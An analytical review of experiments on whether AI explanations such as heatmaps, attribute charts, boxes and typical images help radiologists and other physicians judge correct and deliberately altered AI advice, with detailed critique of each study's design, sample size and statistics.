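Readers who had a heatmap opened it on 83% of the mammograms, about as often as readers opened the advice (84%), and kept it open for 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds. When readers had the case attributes, they looked at them for more than two seconds on only 9% of the mammograms, or one or two out of 15 for the average reader.

The experiment therefore barely tested the attributes. In practice, the full-explanation group and the four groups in the priming study used little explanation beyond the heatmaps. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found a strong association between how often readers opened the attributes and how accurate they were, but this may be because careful readers open more of the available information.

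Attributes can influence radiologists who pay attention to them. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists judged the malignancy of lung nodules using a model's prediction and different amounts of explanation. When the prediction was right, they did best if they also saw attribute scores and prototypes (sample nodules for comparison). When it was wrong, the explanations could persuade them to accept it. The radiologists had less information than they would in practice, which may have made them rely more on the explanations. Still, the contrast with the mammography experiment suggests that its readers would have reacted to the attributes if the chart had been harder to ignore.

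The heatmap did get a fair trial, but readers used it in an unexpected way.

| What readers opened before deciding | Share of mammograms |
|---|---|
| Heatmap first, then advice | 52% |
| Advice only | 23% |
| Advice first, then heatmap | 9% |
| Heatmap only | 8% |
| Neither | 8% |

These shares seem to include the group that had no heatmap. If that group made up a seventh of the readers, the others opened the heatmap before the advice on about 60% of their mammograms. An explanation is supposed to help readers judge advice they have already seen, but this one usually showed them where to look before they knew what the AI had concluded.

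The heatmap also revealed part of the AI's conclusion, since red meant a high probability of malignant tissue. Readers had looked at the heatmap for half of the mammograms on which they left the advice unopened. So the 61% accuracy without advice does not measure unaided reading, even setting aside that readers chose which advice to skip.

The heatmap was also poorly suited to catching the errors in this experiment. It shows where a finding is, but most of the wrong advice was about how suspicious the finding was. If the AI puts a mass in category 4 and the right answer is 3, a heatmap that correctly covers the mass doesn't help the reader choose between the two. The shape and margin of the mass would help, but those were in the chart that few readers opened.

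Another uncertainty is how well the heatmaps matched the wrong advice. The senior radiologist drew them by identifying the area most likely to look pathological. If the radiologist based them on the image, a heatmap could have contradicted advice that was too low and so helped the reader notice the error. Heatmaps based on the advice would have reinforced the error. A real system could produce either kind, and the two should have opposite effects on over-reliance.

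Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that readers preferred the heatmap because it resembles the way they already think about images and takes little effort. They add that the heatmap may have narrowed readers' attention and contributed to their scoring too high (20% of decisions) more often than too low (16%). This is possible, but confirming it would require a comparison with the group that had no heatmap.

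### How readers arrived at right and wrong answers

The researchers sorted the decisions into pathways by whether readers had opened the advice, whether the advice was right, and how their final score compared with the correct one. The table leaves out a few rare pathways.

| Final score | How the reader got there | Share of such scores | Mean time per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Opened right advice and agreed | 76% | No clear pattern |
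| Correct | Opened wrong advice and rejected it | 13% | 89 s |
| Correct | Did not open the advice | 15% | 63 s |
| Too high | Opened advice that was also too high | About a third | 113 s |
| Too high | Opened right advice and went higher | 46% | 95 s |
| Too high | Did not open the advice | 17% | 59 s |
| Too low | Opened advice that was also too low | 54% | 75 s |
| Too low | Opened right advice and went lower | About a quarter | 82 s |
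| Too low | Did not open the advice | 18% | 67 s |

The shares of correct scores add up to 104%. The 13% for rejecting wrong advice should be about 10%, going by the accuracy rates reported elsewhere in the article.

Explanations are meant to prevent errors in which a reader opens wrong advice and errs in the same direction. Multiplying out the percentages gives roughly 420 such errors among about 990 wrong decisions. In about 360 others, the reader opened correct advice and still chose a different category. In most of these, readers scored a benign finding too high. Some readers also lowered correct scores of 4 or 5, and 95% of the decisions that went below correct advice came from people who read at least five mammograms a week.

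When readers disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time, so an intervention that only made them warier of the AI would have been risky here. Heatmaps gave them little help in telling the eight wrong suggestions from the 22 right ones.

Readers who agreed with advice that was too high spent 113 seconds on the mammogram, longer than those who correctly rejected wrong advice, so the times don't support haste as the only reason readers followed wrong advice. Perhaps they looked for something to justify the high score and found it. Advice that was too low gives readers nothing to look for, and those who agreed with it took about the average time. However, the mammograms differ between pathways, so some of the difference in time may come from the images. Over the whole experiment, readers were more accurate on the mammograms that took them longer than average.

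### How much the null result can bear

With seven groups and 92 readers, an even split gives about 13 readers per group. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing the means of two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

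*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation between readers. With 13 readers per group, *d* comes to about 1.1, which is a very large effect.

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, readers' accuracy on wrong advice had a standard deviation of between 9 and 14 percentage points, depending on experience. If the readers here varied as much, an explanation would have had to change accuracy on wrong advice by 10 to 15 points for the effect to have a good chance of being detected. The true threshold is probably higher, because each reader here received eight wrong suggestions instead of 12, which makes individual scores noisier. A heatmap that raised accuracy on wrong advice from 28% to 36% would be useful, but this experiment would probably not have detected the improvement.

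The 2,760 decisions make the study look larger than it is, because they come from 92 people who looked at the same 15 mammograms. Naqvi and colleagues warn against treating repeated measurements of the same people as independent observations. They also say that pilot studies lack the power to detect effects, and Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues call their study a pilot.

The measure of error is a second problem. The article reports mean errors of 0.05 of a BI-RADS category for readers with little experience of AI or CAD and 0.06 for those with much experience. But 36% of all decisions were off by at least one category, so the average error, ignoring direction, must be at least 0.36. The reported means can be so close to zero only if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. If the researchers compared the explanation groups in the same way, an explanation that halved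 the errors in both directions would hardly have changed the mean error.

Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure, since a ten-point gain only on cases with wrong advice would raise it by less than three points. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues concede that the uneven mix of cases with right and wrong advice limited their analysis within the groups. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the heatmap changed how readers handled wrong advice.

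A non-significant difference is weak evidence that the explanations didn't work, though this doesn't mean that they did. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes a stronger test. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, say five percentage points. They can then conclude that there is no meaningful effect if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. With 13 readers per group and the spread that Dratsch and colleagues found, the interval would reach six to nine points on either side of the observed difference, so even two groups with identical scores would have failed this test.

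*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that most of the 34 studies that measured decisions found an improvement in diagnostic accuracy, while four found no significant change. The mammography experiment is therefore in the minority, but this doesn't settle whether explanations improve accuracy, because null results are harder to publish and some of the positive studies compared AI plus explanation with no AI at all.

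In *AI better to be good!* (2023), a statement from VU Amsterdam, lead author Rezazade Mehrizi says we should be "less wishful" about measures such as explanations. That seems a fair warning to anyone who assumes a heatmap will make radiologists think critically. The abstract's claim of a "limited effect" is harder to defend, because the experiment could not have ruled out a moderate effect.

### Weaknesses that affect the 50-point gap

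The experiment had no group that worked without AI advice, and it used a fixed set of wrong suggestions. These limitations matter less for the comparison between groups than for the difference between results with right and wrong advice, because every group saw the same images with the same advice.

Mammogram 10 shows that the images affected the answers. The AI scored its left breast too high, but the readers' average score did not follow. It was also the only mammogram on which readers opened advice that was too high and then scored too low. Presumably something in the image looked harmless enough to outweigh the AI's advice. For the other seven wrong suggestions, the image may have pushed readers in the same direction as the advice, and some of them would have made the same mistake without it.

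An unaided score for every breast would have shown how often that happened. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents categorized 223 breasts without AI and then with it, and changed their category in only 9.7% of readings. Without their first answers, an observer could have mistaken much of their agreement with the AI for its influence. The residents used a real AI and may have felt bound by their first answers, so the 9.7% doesn't apply to the other experiment.

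Having the same radiologists read under every condition also removes differences between readers, which account for most of the statistical power that small groups lose. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes such a study, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps.

Some of the data for a partial check may already exist, because the software recorded when readers first entered a score and how often they changed it. The researchers could compare scores entered before a reader opened the advice or the heatmap with that reader's final scores for the same mammograms. This would show how many readers changed their scores, although the readers would again have selected the mammograms themselves.

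Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Participants read the images at home or at work on their own screens, which may have hidden fine abnormalities such as microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer), even with a zoom function. The researchers also couldn't control lighting or distractions. Poor image quality would make readers less sure of their own judgment and perhaps more willing to accept the AI's, so the advice may have influenced them more than it would in a reading room.

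### Did the videos change anyone's attitude?

The article does not report measuring readers' attitudes before or after the videos, so the null result for priming has at least three possible explanations. The videos may not have changed what readers thought of AI. They may have changed it, but the effect may have worn off during the roughly 20 minutes of reading. Or readers may have kept the new attitude and still decided each case as they would have without it.

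The researchers lean towards something like the last explanation. Most participants had little experience with AI but knew how to read mammograms, so in the researchers' view a general message about AI mattered little compared with the image, the heatmap and the advice in front of them. This is plausible, but they did not measure attitudes, so they cannot distinguish it from the other two explanations.

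They also point to differences between the groups in particular pathways. Of the correct decisions that readers made without opening the advice, 1% came from the group that saw the positive video, 6% from the negative group, 25% from the mixed group and 27% from the group without explanations. The mixed group's share does not necessarily mean that a mixed message makes people more independent. It amounts to fewer than 70 decisions, and since each reader made 30, about four readers who never opened the advice could have produced them all.

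Accounting for group sizes shrinks another of these differences. Of the decisions that went below correct advice, 96% came from readers who had not seen the positive video. But six of the seven groups had not seen it, so if the groups were equal in size, we would expect about 86% by chance.

The full-explanation and no-video groups both had the heatmap and the attributes but no video, so differences between them give a sense of how much results can vary by chance. Readers in the full-explanation group occasionally scored a breast too high after opening advice that was too low, but readers in the no-video group never did. A similar difference after a video is therefore weak evidence that the video caused it. Asking all four priming groups a few questions about AI before and after the video would at least have shown whether there was a change in attitude that could have affected the readings.

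## Do heatmaps make radiologists more accurate or harder to mislead?

The 2023 mammography experiment divided 92 readers into seven groups, which were too small to show whether heatmaps changed how readers handled wrong advice. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) instead had every reader work under every condition. The radiologists followed wrong advice half as often with heatmaps, which is the strongest result in favour of heatmaps so far.

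### Six radiologists and 200 mammograms

Six breast radiologists at one centre, two each with low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times: without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a heatmap. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the sessions were at least a month apart. The AI assigned each examination a category similar to a BI-RADS category, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of these by one step, which altered 60 cases per reader, or 360 across all six readers, in each AI session. Readers saw the advice before deciding in half of these cases and only after a first reading in the other half.

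When the wrong advice came first, readers followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 (17.8%) with them. When it came second, they wrongly revised a correct first reading in 61 cases (33.9%) without heatmaps and in 31 (17.2%) with them.

| Experience | Followed wrong advice shown first, no heatmap | The same, with heatmap | Wrongly revised a correct first reading, no heatmap |
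|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.7% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Medium | 36.7% | about 17% | 35.0% |
| High | 30.0% | about 17% | 28.3% |
| All six | 36.1% | 17.8% | 33.9% |

The middle row is calculated by subtraction from the totals. Each percentage in the first three rows is based on two readers and 60 decisions. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed wrong advice 13 fewer times and the most experienced pair about eight fewer times. The apparent extra benefit for juniors is therefore a difference of about five decisions, which one unusual reader could explain.

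Pesapane's team recommends an unaided first reading as a safeguard, but it seems to have protected these readers very little, since 33.9% is hardly below 36.1%. The true rate at which readers gave up a correct answer may be even higher, because the 180 cases include some in which the first reading was already wrong. If readers were initially right in 86% of the cases, their unaided accuracy on the unaltered ones, they abandoned a correct reading about 39% of the time without heatmaps and 20% with them. Their relative self-reliance would then have risen from 61% to 80%.

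On cases with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the advice, so it doesn't show whether heatmaps also made readers reject some correct advice they would otherwise have accepted. Even a small loss of this kind would matter in a clinic, because with an AI that is right 95% of the time, losing one percentage point of accuracy when the advice is correct cancels a gain of 18 points when it is wrong.

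### What else could have halved the errors

AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions "sequential" and mentions no variation in their order. If everyone went through them in the same order, the heatmaps always came with the third reading of the same cases. By then the readers knew the images better and had worked through 200 recommendations, 60 of them off by a category, so some had probably noticed that the AI was unreliable. Either change could make them follow wrong advice less often, even without heatmaps. Giving three of the six readers their heatmaps in the second session would have separated these effects from the effect of the heatmaps.

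The heatmaps may also have revealed which advice was false. They came from Grad-CAM, the method that medical imaging studies use most often. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a set of coarse maps, each with high values where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much a slight increase in each map would change the score for a chosen category, weights the maps by that amount and adds them up. The bright areas of the heatmap are those that raised the score for that category.

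If a network puts a mass in category 4 ("suspicious") and researchers change the displayed advice to category 3 ("probably benign"), the heatmap still shows the evidence for a 4 unless they recompute it. The radiologist then sees a bright patch over a mass labeled "probably benign" and has good reason to look again. A real error is less likely to come with this clue, because the advice and the heatmap both come from the same faulty analysis. If a network misses a cancer, its heatmap may well leave the cancer unmarked too.

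AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report how the researchers produced the heatmaps for the altered cases. They could have avoided the problem by having Grad-CAM draw heatmaps for the false category, since it can draw one for any category. Readers would then have had to resist both wrong advice and an explanation that supported it, which is closer to what happens when a product fails.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment that gives some reason for caution. Clinicians, not specifically radiologists, received predictions from a systematically biased AI. They were right 61.7% of the time with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experiment involved a different kind of error, but it also used different readers and tasks, so the kind of error is only one possible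 reason for the different results.

### The odds ratios don't match the counts

Pesapane and colleagues also estimated the effect with a statistical model that accounts for the same readers seeing the same cases repeatedly. The estimated effect was weaker than in the raw counts.

Without heatmaps, readers followed the wrong advice 65 times and resisted it 115 times, for odds of 0.57. With heatmaps, they followed it 32 times and resisted it 148 times, for odds of 0.22. The odds ratio is 0.38, where 1 would mean no effect. The statistical model's adjusted odds ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). For wrongly revised first readings, the odds ratio was 0.41 from the counts and 0.61 from the model.

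Allowing for differences between readers and between cases usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, because pooling readers who differ dilutes the effect. Here the odds ratio moved closer to 1, possibly because the model also adjusted for something that differed between the sessions, such as reading time.

The width of the model's interval suggests another reason. A ratio of 0.38 based on 180 decisions per condition has an interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.62, so its upper end is 2.7 times its lower end. The upper end of the model's interval is only 1.6 times its lower end. An estimate that precise would require about four times as many decisions. Having the same people read the same cases twice adds some precision, but not that much.

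So the model probably included many decisions besides the 360 with altered advice. If the AI's unaltered advice was wrong in those other decisions, the weaker odds ratio would mean that heatmaps helped less against the AI's own errors than against errors introduced by altering its advice. This is an inference from the published figures, and the model's full specification might contradict it. An odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce a 36% rate of following wrong advice to about 24%, whereas in the counts it fell to 18%.

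Six readers is also a small sample for any statistical model. Even if the heatmaps had helped all six, a simple test that treats each reader as one observation would give *p* = 0.03, well above the *p* < 0.001 that the team reports. Given the smaller value, these six people probably behaved differently in the heatmap session, but it is much weaker evidence about radiologists elsewhere.

### What a heatmap adds once the advice is there

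Tests are more realistic when the AI makes its own mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts an experiment with neurosurgeons as a positive result for explanations, but nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's advice.

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The neurosurgeons judged each scan without AI, then with a prediction from the researchers' AI, which was 88.0% accurate, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

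This result is not obviously due to a poor heatmap method. Jin and Fatehi chose SmoothGrad after comparing, by computer, how truthfully 16 common methods explained the model. SmoothGrad makes many slightly noisy copies of an image, computes a heatmap for each and averages them, which reduces random speckles.

The review adds that 31% of the decision changes prompted by the explanations were wrong and 69% were right. These figures rest on very few decisions, because the heatmap usually didn't change anyone's mind. The 35 neurosurgeons made 875 judgments, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points amounts to seven more correct ones. If each change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, about 18 changes would produce that net gain, with five or six of them wrong.

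The neurosurgeons were already about as accurate as the AI before they saw the heatmap. To improve much further, they would have had to recognize the AI's mistakes, and the heatmaps could have helped with that only if they had looked different when the AI was wrong.

Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) showed radiologists the heatmap before the advice instead of after it (*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*). Four radiologists classified 200 suspicious breast masses as benign or malignant, and the researchers checked their answers against biopsies. To make the heatmaps, the researchers covered one part of the image at a time, recorded how much the prediction changed, and gave a strong colour to the parts that changed it a lot.

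| What the radiologists saw | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Image and heatmap | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Image, heatmap, prediction and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The heatmap alone made no significant difference. The 2.8-point gain came only after the AI had also displayed its prediction and a certainty percentage. No group saw those two without a heatmap, so the heatmap could still have helped alongside them. All four radiologists said the certainty percentage influenced their trust in the prediction, and they reported revising their first answer when it was 70–80% and the heatmap looked plausible.

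One number in the table must be wrong. The sensitivity and specificity in the second row imply an accuracy of 76.5%, not 75.3%. If 76.5% is correct, the heatmap would account for about half of the eventual gain. However, 55% of the changes that readers made based on the heatmap alone were wrong, which fits the lower figure better.

The final 77.8% is higher than both the radiologists' own accuracy and that of the AI, which was right on 73% of the masses. Such a result is unusual in these experiments. The radiologists achieved it by changing their answers selectively, on average only 21 times over the two stages with AI, and 64% of the changes were right.

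But their judgments were inconsistent even without AI. When they classified the masses again after six weeks, still without seeing any AI output, their agreement with their own first answers (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.31 and 0.60. With two equally common answers, that means each radiologist changed their answer on roughly 20% to 35% of the masses. Because the study had only four readers and they were this inconsistent, the 2.8-point effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

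The evidence that personality affects how easily AI persuades a radiologist is also weak. Jungmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between neuroticism and the number of changed answers, but it was one of ten correlations they calculated from four people.

The 2026 review summarizes two studies of other clinicians that likewise found no benefit from adding a heatmap or similar map to the AI's advice. In one, sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when they saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions. In the other, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, maps of the tumour's location lowered accuracy compared with the plainest version of the advice, and the clinicians found the more detailed displays harder to understand.

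### Finding a lesion and judging one

The null results also come from tasks where the difficulty lay in judging a known abnormality, and a heatmap provides little information for that judgment. Jungmann and colleagues cropped each mammogram around the mass, so the radiologists already knew where to look. The heatmap mostly highlighted the border between the mass and the surrounding tissue, which the radiologists found unintuitive at first because they were looking for features such as distorted tissue. The neurosurgeons knew that each patient had a glioma and only had to grade it.

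In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises radiologists to treat it as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance.

A heatmap should be more useful when the hard part is finding the abnormality. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested this with lung lesions, which are often small and easy to overlook on a chest X-ray. Radiologists had up to 35 minutes to judge whether each of 50 images showed at least one lesion. All of them saw a score from a real AI for each image. The researchers told them that a score below 90 indicated a possible lesion and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. A randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap.

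This is the cleanest comparison of advice with and without a heatmap among the experiments with radiologists. Nobody read the same images twice, so practice and memory cannot explain a difference between the groups. The 5,650 readings imply about 113 radiologists, or about 56 per group. Groups of this size can detect an effect about half as large as the 2023 mammography experiment could, which was about 1.1 standard deviations by the same formula. The paper, which also covers a quality inspection task in manufacturing, concludes that explanations improve performance, as its title says.

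Only seven of the 50 X-rays contained a lesion, so a reader who never reported one would have been right 86% of the time. A heatmap could improve a reader's overall accuracy by preventing false alarms on the 43 normal images, without helping anyone find a cancer. For safety, sensitivity on the seven abnormal images matters more, above all on those the AI missed. Each lesion changes a radiologist's measured sensitivity by about 14 percentage points, so individual scores are very rough and only the average over many radiologists is informative.

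The 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues with eight chest X-rays also tested the effect of showing doctors where to look. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine took part. They received correct diagnostic advice, sometimes with a mark on the image showing the area the advice was based on. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or to a human radiologist.

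Gaube's team concluded that the marks improved diagnostic accuracy, though the size of the improvement is less clear. AuntMinnieEurope reports gains of 5.66% for the non-radiologists and 3.41% for the radiologists, but it presents them as the difference between advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human, so they don't measure how much the marks helped. Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), which does not establish that they gained more than the radiologists did. On eight X-rays, the two gains differ by less than a fifth of an image per person.

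Still, it makes sense that non-radiologists would benefit more. A mark can show an emergency doctor a faint abnormality that a radiologist would have seen anyway. But the advice was always correct, so the experiment measured only how marks help readers accept good advice. The same marks might make bad advice more persuasive, and non-radiologists may be less able than radiologists to recognize a misleading mark.

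The 2026 review covers two studies of prostate MRI, each with ten clinicians, in which heatmaps and similar displays did not help readers detect lesions more accurately. Radiologists rated the displays poorly because the displays located the lesions badly.

By this reasoning, Pesapane and colleagues should have found little benefit from heatmaps, because the errors they planted were in a finding's category, not its location. Perhaps the coloured patches made readers re-examine the mass, as he recommends, and a second look was enough to reject the false category. If so, the benefit could carry over to a clinic. It would carry over much less if readers instead noticed that the heatmap clashed with the falsified advice, or had learned by the third session to distrust the AI.

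### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Readers | What the heatmap or mark was compared with | The AI's errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Advice alone, same readers in another session | 30% of advice shifted by one category | Followed wrong advice shown first: 36.1% without, 17.8% with |
| Jungmann and colleagues | 4 radiologists | No AI | The model's own, 27% of cases | 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with heatmap, 77.8% with prediction and certainty too |
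| Jin and colleagues | 35 neurosurgeons | Advice alone, same scan moments earlier | The model's own, about 12% of cases | 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with advice, 88.5% with heatmap too |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* | About 113 radiologists | Advice alone, separate random groups | The model's own | Better performance with heatmap |
| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists, 117 other doctors | Advice alone | None | Higher accuracy with mark |

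Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the heatmap with. The 2026 review includes comparisons with a baseline either without explanations or without any AI. It counts the study by Jin and colleagues as positive because radiologists did better with AI plus a heatmap than with no AI, although adding the heatmap to the AI's advice made almost no difference. The review also cites Jungmann and colleagues for an improvement in accuracy, although their heatmap did not help on its own. At least one of the review's positive results, and probably several, are therefore better evidence for AI advice than for explanations.

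The positive studies also tend to be small. In the review, 33 of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the 51 as having a high risk of bias. The eight with a low risk of bias include the study of neurosurgeons, in which the heatmap made no significant difference, and the breast cancer study, in which additional detail lowered accuracy. In another of the eight, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses. Because these physicians ignored the advice as well as the heatmaps, that result is weak evidence about heatmaps in particular.

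Sample size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The lung lesion experiment was large and found a positive effect, while the neurosurgical one was fairly large and found almost no effect. The difference between finding a lesion and judging one fits both results. No experiment has tested this directly by giving the same radiologists the same kind of heatmap for both tasks, so it is the most plausible explanation but not an established one.

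There is much less evidence on whether heatmaps make radiologists harder to mislead. Average accuracy doesn't measure this, and only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found harm. In one of the two studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time whatever explanation they saw, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

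One of the two protective designs presented similar cases, and the other set out evidence for and against a diagnosis. Neither was an ordinary heatmap. The reviewers stopped searching in November 2025, before Pesapane and colleagues published their experiment. That experiment adds a third positive result, the first of the three to come from heatmaps.

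## Which kinds of explanation do radiologists trust, and is that trust deserved?

Software can explain its advice by drawing a box around a region of the patient's image or by showing the image next to a typical case of the disease. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared these two approaches in 2022. Physicians agreed faster with advice that came with a box, even when the advice was wrong. In surveys and interviews, radiologists also tend to favour explanations that point to a place in the image, though their preferences are weak evidence of what makes them more accurate.

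### Boxes and typical images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study of 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents, so the results mostly describe doctors in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays online with a short clinical history, and opened each image before seeing advice from an invented AI. The researchers told the physicians that the AI performed about as well as experts.

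Each physician got right advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Every image therefore came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so differences in difficulty between images cannot explain the effect of wrong advice, although they could in the 2023 mammography experiment.

One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the AI. The other saw a typical image of the suggested disease and a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's image. Prinster's team counts the typical image as a global explanation, although it is one example chosen for one case. Three radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand.

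| | Boxes (local) | Typical image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 75% of the time | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 95% of the time | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 25% of the time | 40.9% | 40.9% |

The last three rows apply the accuracy formula to the first two. Compared with the other kind of explanation, boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice is right and lower it by 2.5 when it is wrong. Boxes therefore do better whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time, as any AI accurate enough to sell would be. But even with boxes, physicians would add almost nothing to the accuracy of an AI that is right 75% of the time on its own.

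About half of the 7.5 points came from two X-rays. When the advice was correct, accuracy on a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) was 97% with boxes and 80% with a typical image. On a rib fracture, it was 64% with boxes and 46% with a typical image. A typical image of a broken rib doesn't show which of the patient's ribs to check, and this fits the earlier evidence that pointing to an abnormality helps most when it is hard to find.

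The 2.5-point loss was not statistically significant. It is based on 429 readings, with a rough 95% interval from an 11-point loss to a 6-point gain. Prinster's team acknowledges that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference when the advice was wrong, which is the difference that matters most for safety.

### If a missed disease counts for more

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that every error the boxes prevent is a false alarm and every error they add is a missed disease. If the AI is right 75% of the time, boxes would prevent about 56 errors and add about six per 1,000 X-rays. They would do more harm than good if a missed disease were more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, which could be true of a cancer or a collapsed lung.

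At the pessimistic end of the interval, a loss of 11 points, boxes would add about 27 errors. A missed disease would then need to be only about twice as bad as a false alarm to reverse the conclusion. The case for the boxes is stronger with a more accurate AI, and if it is right 95% of the time, the two ratios rise to 57 and about 13.

But the errors in the experiment did not divide this way. Seven of the eight X-rays showed something abnormal, so the errors that boxes prevented were mostly failures to accept a correct diagnosis of an injury or disease. When the advice was wrong, one of the largest differences between boxes and typical images was on the normal X-ray, for which the AI suggested pneumonia. Physicians rejected this false alarm in 11 of 28 readings with a typical image and in six of 28 with boxes. Excluding that X-ray, accuracy with wrong advice was 24.3% for typical images and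 23.9% for boxes. Counting missed disease more heavily would therefore have made boxes look better in this experiment.

That isn't much reassurance for a hospital, because the advice wrongly called an abnormal X-ray normal in only one case, a hernia. Physicians got that case right in five of 25 readings with a typical image and five of 23 with boxes. We can learn very little from these 48 readings about cancers that an AI overlooks.

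### The missing comparison

Every physician in the experiment saw an explanation, so the 7.5-point difference could mean that boxes raised accuracy above what advice without an explanation would achieve, that typical images lowered it, or both. The experiment also can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none when the advice is wrong.

The 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues offers an indirect comparison because it drew on the same set of chest X-ray cases. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* attributes gains of 5.66 percentage points for non-radiologists and 3.41 for radiologists to adding arrows to the image, whereas AuntMinnieEurope attributed them to labelling the advice as AI. The analysis excluded two of the eight cases, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because of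 a technical fault.

These figures, weighted to match the mix of doctors in Prinster's experiment, suggest that an arrow raises accuracy by about 4.3 points when the advice is right. If a box does the same, that accounts for a little over half of the 7.5-point difference, and typical images would have made physicians less accurate than advice alone. This could happen if physicians reject a correct diagnosis because the patient's image differs from the typical one. But the estimate compares two experiments with different participants and displays, so it is only a reason to run the missing comparison.

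The benefit of arrows may also be smaller for AI advice than these averages suggest. Gaube's statistical model gives an odds ratio of 2.30 for arrows on advice labelled as human and implies about 1.3 for advice labelled as AI, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14).

### Agreeing without checking

Prinster's team used a measure it calls simple trust, which combines how far a physician's final diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice with how long the physician considered the advice. In simplified form, a physician who fully adopts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10 points per second, one who fully adopts it after 25 seconds scores 4, and one who completely rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10. The researchers describe a high score as roughly "reliance without verification".

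Overall, simple trust was 1.32 points per second higher with boxes than with typical images. The difference was almost the same for right advice (1.37) and wrong advice (1.32). The main concern from the experiment is that boxes seem to make physicians quicker to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong.

However, the measure can't distinguish trust from convenience. Comparing two X-rays takes longer than looking inside a box, even when the physician is equally careful with both. Physicians spent about 19.6 seconds on wrong advice with boxes and 23.5 seconds with typical images, while their accuracy was nearly the same. So most of the increase in simple trust for wrong advice probably came from the shorter time, not from more frequent agreement. Some physicians may have checked the boxes just as thoroughly in less time.

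The software also made it easy to agree with the AI. It filled in the AI's suggestion as the physician's answer. Physicians could accept, edit or discard it, and only those who discarded it had to write a diagnosis from scratch. This could have raised simple trust in both groups.

If boxes had only made physicians more willing to accept advice, physicians should also have followed wrong advice much more often. According to the team's statistical model, boxes multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.4 when the advice was right. If boxes had multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by the same factor, accuracy with wrong advice would have dropped from 26% to about 13%. It was 23.6%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

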